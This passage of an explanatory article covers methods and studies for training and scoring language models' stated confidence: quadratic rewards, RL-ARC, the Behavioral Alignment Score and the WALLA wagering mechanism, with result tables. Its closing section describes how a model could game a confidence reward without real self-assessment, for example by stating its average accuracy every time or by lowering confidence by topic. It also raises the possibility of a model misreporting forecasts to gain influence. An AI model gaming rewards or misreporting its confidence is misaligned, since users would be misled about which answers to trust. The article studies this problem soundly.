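| Accuracy and quadratic rule | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The combined reward almost eliminated calibration error on the trained task and lowered accuracy by one percentage point. On the other tasks, calibration error halved but remained large. When the researchers trained the model on mathematics in a second experiment, its calibration error was 0.10 with the combined reward and 0.26 with the accuracy reward, and its accuracy was nearly the same. On unrelated tasks, the combined reward gave a calibration error of 0.25 and a sensitivity of 0.60.

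They also compared the effect of the reward with that of a prompt. Asking the model trained only for accuracy to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence reduced its calibration error on the original task from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the combined reward had an error of 0.09 even without writing such an analysis, so most of the improvement came from the training rather than the prompt.

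The trained model's confidence levels could still be inconsistent. The researchers had it answer each question many times and added up its average confidence in each distinct answer. Only one answer can be right, so the sum should not exceed 100%. It was close to 100% on the trained task but higher on unfamiliar ones. In de Finetti's terms, a sum above 100% is like paying 60 pence each for tickets on two rival answers, where a ticket pays £1 if its answer is right. The buyer spends £1.20 and can't get back more than £1.

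Later researchers have changed the reward. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) extends the method to models that give a distribution over several answers, much as the children divided their counters between boxes. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, have the model state two confidences, a in its answer and r in its reasoning, and subtract a further penalty from the combined reward. The penalty is a multiple of (a − r)² when the answer is right and of r² when it is wrong. They trained three models on mathematics and tested them on other reasoning and factual questions:

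| Model | Reward | Accuracy, mathematics | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks | Sensitivity, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Accuracy only | 56.9% | 47.6% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| | Damani and colleagues | 54.8% | 46.0% | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| | Lee and Lee | 56.5% | 47.3% | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-8B | Accuracy only | 66.6% | 47.2% | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| | Damani and colleagues | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.22 | 0.66 |
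| | Lee and Lee | 66.1% | 51.6% | 0.17 | 0.69 |
| Llama-8B | Accuracy only | 59.5% | 40.5% | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| | Damani and colleagues | 52.1% | 42.1% | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| | Lee and Lee | 56.7% | 43.3% | 0.19 | 0.64 |

Training with the combined reward lowered the Llama model's accuracy in mathematics by more than seven points, far more than Damani and colleagues had found. An honest best answer gets the highest reward under this scheme, but training doesn't always find the most rewarded behaviour.

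Lee and Lee's reward is also no longer a proper scoring rule. If both multiples are 1 and the model can choose the two confidences freely, a model that is 70% sure of its answer maximizes its expected reward by reporting about 58%. Models are usually overconfident on unfamiliar questions, so a reward that lowers their reports would reduce calibration error on those questions even if the models had learned nothing new about their own reliability. Two of the three models showed no change in sensitivity, which fits this explanation.

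### BAS, a score for every threshold

Calibration error penalizes a 20-point gap equally whether the model is overconfident or underconfident. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, propose the Behavioral Alignment Score, which is based on the harm that errors do to people who rely on the model. It assumes that each user accepts an answer only if the model's stated confidence, s, is at least the user's threshold, t. An accepted answer is worth 1 to the user if it is right and −t/(1 − t) if it is wrong, and a rejected answer is worth 0. The score also assumes that all thresholds from 0 to 1 are equally common.

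If the answer is right, every user with a threshold below s gains 1, so the score is s. If it is wrong, the score is the total loss of the same users:

−∫₀ˢ t/(1 − t) dt = s + ln(1 − s).

| Stated confidence | Score if right | Score if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | −0.19 |
| 70% | 0.70 | −0.50 |
| 90% | 0.90 | −1.40 |
| 99% | 0.99 | −3.62 |

BAS is the average over all the answers. For a given chance of being right, an honest report gives the highest expected score. The quadratic reward has the same structure but weights the thresholds differently. According to a theorem by Tan and colleagues, it is equivalent to giving each threshold t a weight of 2(1 − t), so a user who demands 90% confidence counts a ninth as much as one who demands 10%. BAS weights all thresholds equally, so it penalizes confident errors much more.

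Wu and colleagues tested 12 models on SimpleQA, medical exam questions and problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. Some comparisons came out very differently under the two measures:

| Model and test | Accuracy | Calibration error | BAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, SimpleQA | 19.4% | 0.681 | −2.97 |
| Mistral Medium, SimpleQA | 20.2% | 0.688 | −1.26 |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 21.4% | 0.705 | −1.30 |
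| Llama 3.3, AIME | 8.3% | 0.528 | −3.81 |
| Mistral Small, AIME | 5.0% | 0.625 | −1.68 |

Llama 3.3 has the lowest calibration error of the three on SimpleQA but by far the worst BAS, because it stated near-certainty in more of its wrong answers. All 12 models had a BAS below zero on SimpleQA, so users who trusted a model's stated confidence would have been better off, on average, ignoring the model.

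The lowest scores depend partly on how the researchers cap confidence. A wrong answer at 100% would have an infinite penalty, so they treat anything above 99.99% as 99.99%, which limits the penalty to 8.2 points. A model that writes "100%" when it is wrong therefore loses more than twice as many points as one that writes "99%", though few readers would act differently on the two figures. Scores also depend on the prompt. Llama 3.3's SimpleQA score rose from −2.97 to −0.25, without any training, when the researchers asked it for three possible answers with a probability for each.

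### WALLA, wagers that weight a forecast

A group of models could combine their forecasts by giving more weight to those that stake more. At even odds, this would work poorly, since the most profitable stake is either the minimum or the maximum. In Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, the solution is a charge that rises with the square of the wager. In their mechanism, WALLA, each model submits a prediction and a wager w, and receives

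w(s − b − cw),

where s is the score of its prediction under a proper scoring rule, b is a comparison score based only on the other models, and c is a constant chosen by the organiser. A model that expects to beat the others by A earns wA − cw² on average, which is highest at

w = A/(2c),

or at zero if A is negative. With c = 0.5 and an expected advantage of 0.2, a wager of 0.2 earns 0.02 on average, a wager of 0.1 earns 0.015, and a wager of 0.4 earns nothing. The best wager is therefore a graded measure, though of advantage over the others and not of confidence. A model that is 95% sure of an answer should wager nothing if the others predict equally well.

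Under this mechanism, a model that maximises its average payout does best by predicting honestly, whatever the others do and whatever positive amount it wagers. This is because its prediction affects only s, and a proper scoring rule already makes honesty the best way to raise s. The organiser may pay out more than it collects, but this loss is limited however many models take part.

In the tests, Luo and colleagues left the language models unchanged. For each model, they trained a small network on the payouts to set the wager from the model's internal activity after it read the question. The predictions came directly from token probabilities, so the experiments tested the wagers but not whether a model would misreport its forecast to gain influence.

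In one test, several copies of a medical model answered questions about research papers, and only one copy saw the relevant abstract. When four copies' answers were combined using their wagers, accuracy was 87.0%, compared with 71.7% when every copy had equal weight. With eight copies, the figures were 87.1% and 67.2%. The copy with the abstract was right 87.6% of the time by itself, so the wagers had identified it almost every time. But the wager-based forecasts were less well calibrated than the equally weighted ones.

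When four different models answered general knowledge questions without extra information, WALLA scored 86.8%, while the best single model scored 87.2%. On medical exam questions, WALLA scored 81.2%, compared with 79.8% for the best single model and 76.5% for equal weights.

Wagers can be more useful than confidence for weighting forecasts, as an artificial task with four copies of a model shows. Only one copy had the evidence, which often moved the correct forecast closer to an even chance and so made that copy less confident than the others. When the copies' forecasts were weighted by confidence, the combined forecast was on average 44 percentage points from the correct probability, compared with 33 points for equal weights. Weighting by learned wagers reduced the distance to 9 points and always gave the informed copy the most weight.

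### What trained confidence can hide

The networks that set the wagers may have learned which questions are good to bet on, without assessing the model's own answers. In the test with four copies of the medical model, checking whether there was an abstract was enough to choose a copy. A program that chose from the questions and abstracts alone, with no access to the models' internal activity, scored 87.5%. When Luo and colleagues used four different models and also gave one of them an irrelevant abstract, the program fell to 77.9%, while WALLA reached 81.2%. WALLA's networks therefore used more than the presence of an abstract, but the extra information could still have been the topic or how well the abstract matched the question.

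A model trained to state its confidence could take the same shortcut. If it learns that it usually gets geometry problems wrong, it can lower its confidence on all of them and earn a higher reward. The transfer test used with monkeys also applies to models, and the results on unfamiliar tasks are mixed. Sensitivity was 0.68 for the model trained on paragraphs but only 0.54 for the same base model in Lee and Lee's experiment, even though calibration error there had fallen from 0.50 to 0.16.

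Such a model resembles Anna, who was 60% confident in all ten of her answers and got six right. The combined quadratic reward would give her an average of 0.36. Ben, who was 90% confident in his right answers and 80% confident in his wrong ones, would get only 0.34, although his confidence was lower on every wrong answer. The reward does favour sensitivity when confidence is calibrated, since a perfectly calibrated Ben would get 0.60. But a model that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones still gets more by stating its average accuracy every time than by overclaiming.

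Wu and colleagues got a similar result when they corrected Llama 3.3's confidence after the fact, using its accuracy on 1,000 other SimpleQA questions. Its calibration error fell from 0.68 to 0.015, and its BAS rose from −2.97 to 0.02. A model with the same accuracy that reported 19% confidence in every answer would also have scored 0.02. After the correction, Llama's confidence matched its accuracy on average but gave users almost no help in choosing which answers to trust.

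Developers can separate the two abilities by having a model answer the same question many times and comparing its confidence in the right and wrong attempts. Because the question stays the same, any difference in confidence must come from the answers or the reasoning behind them.
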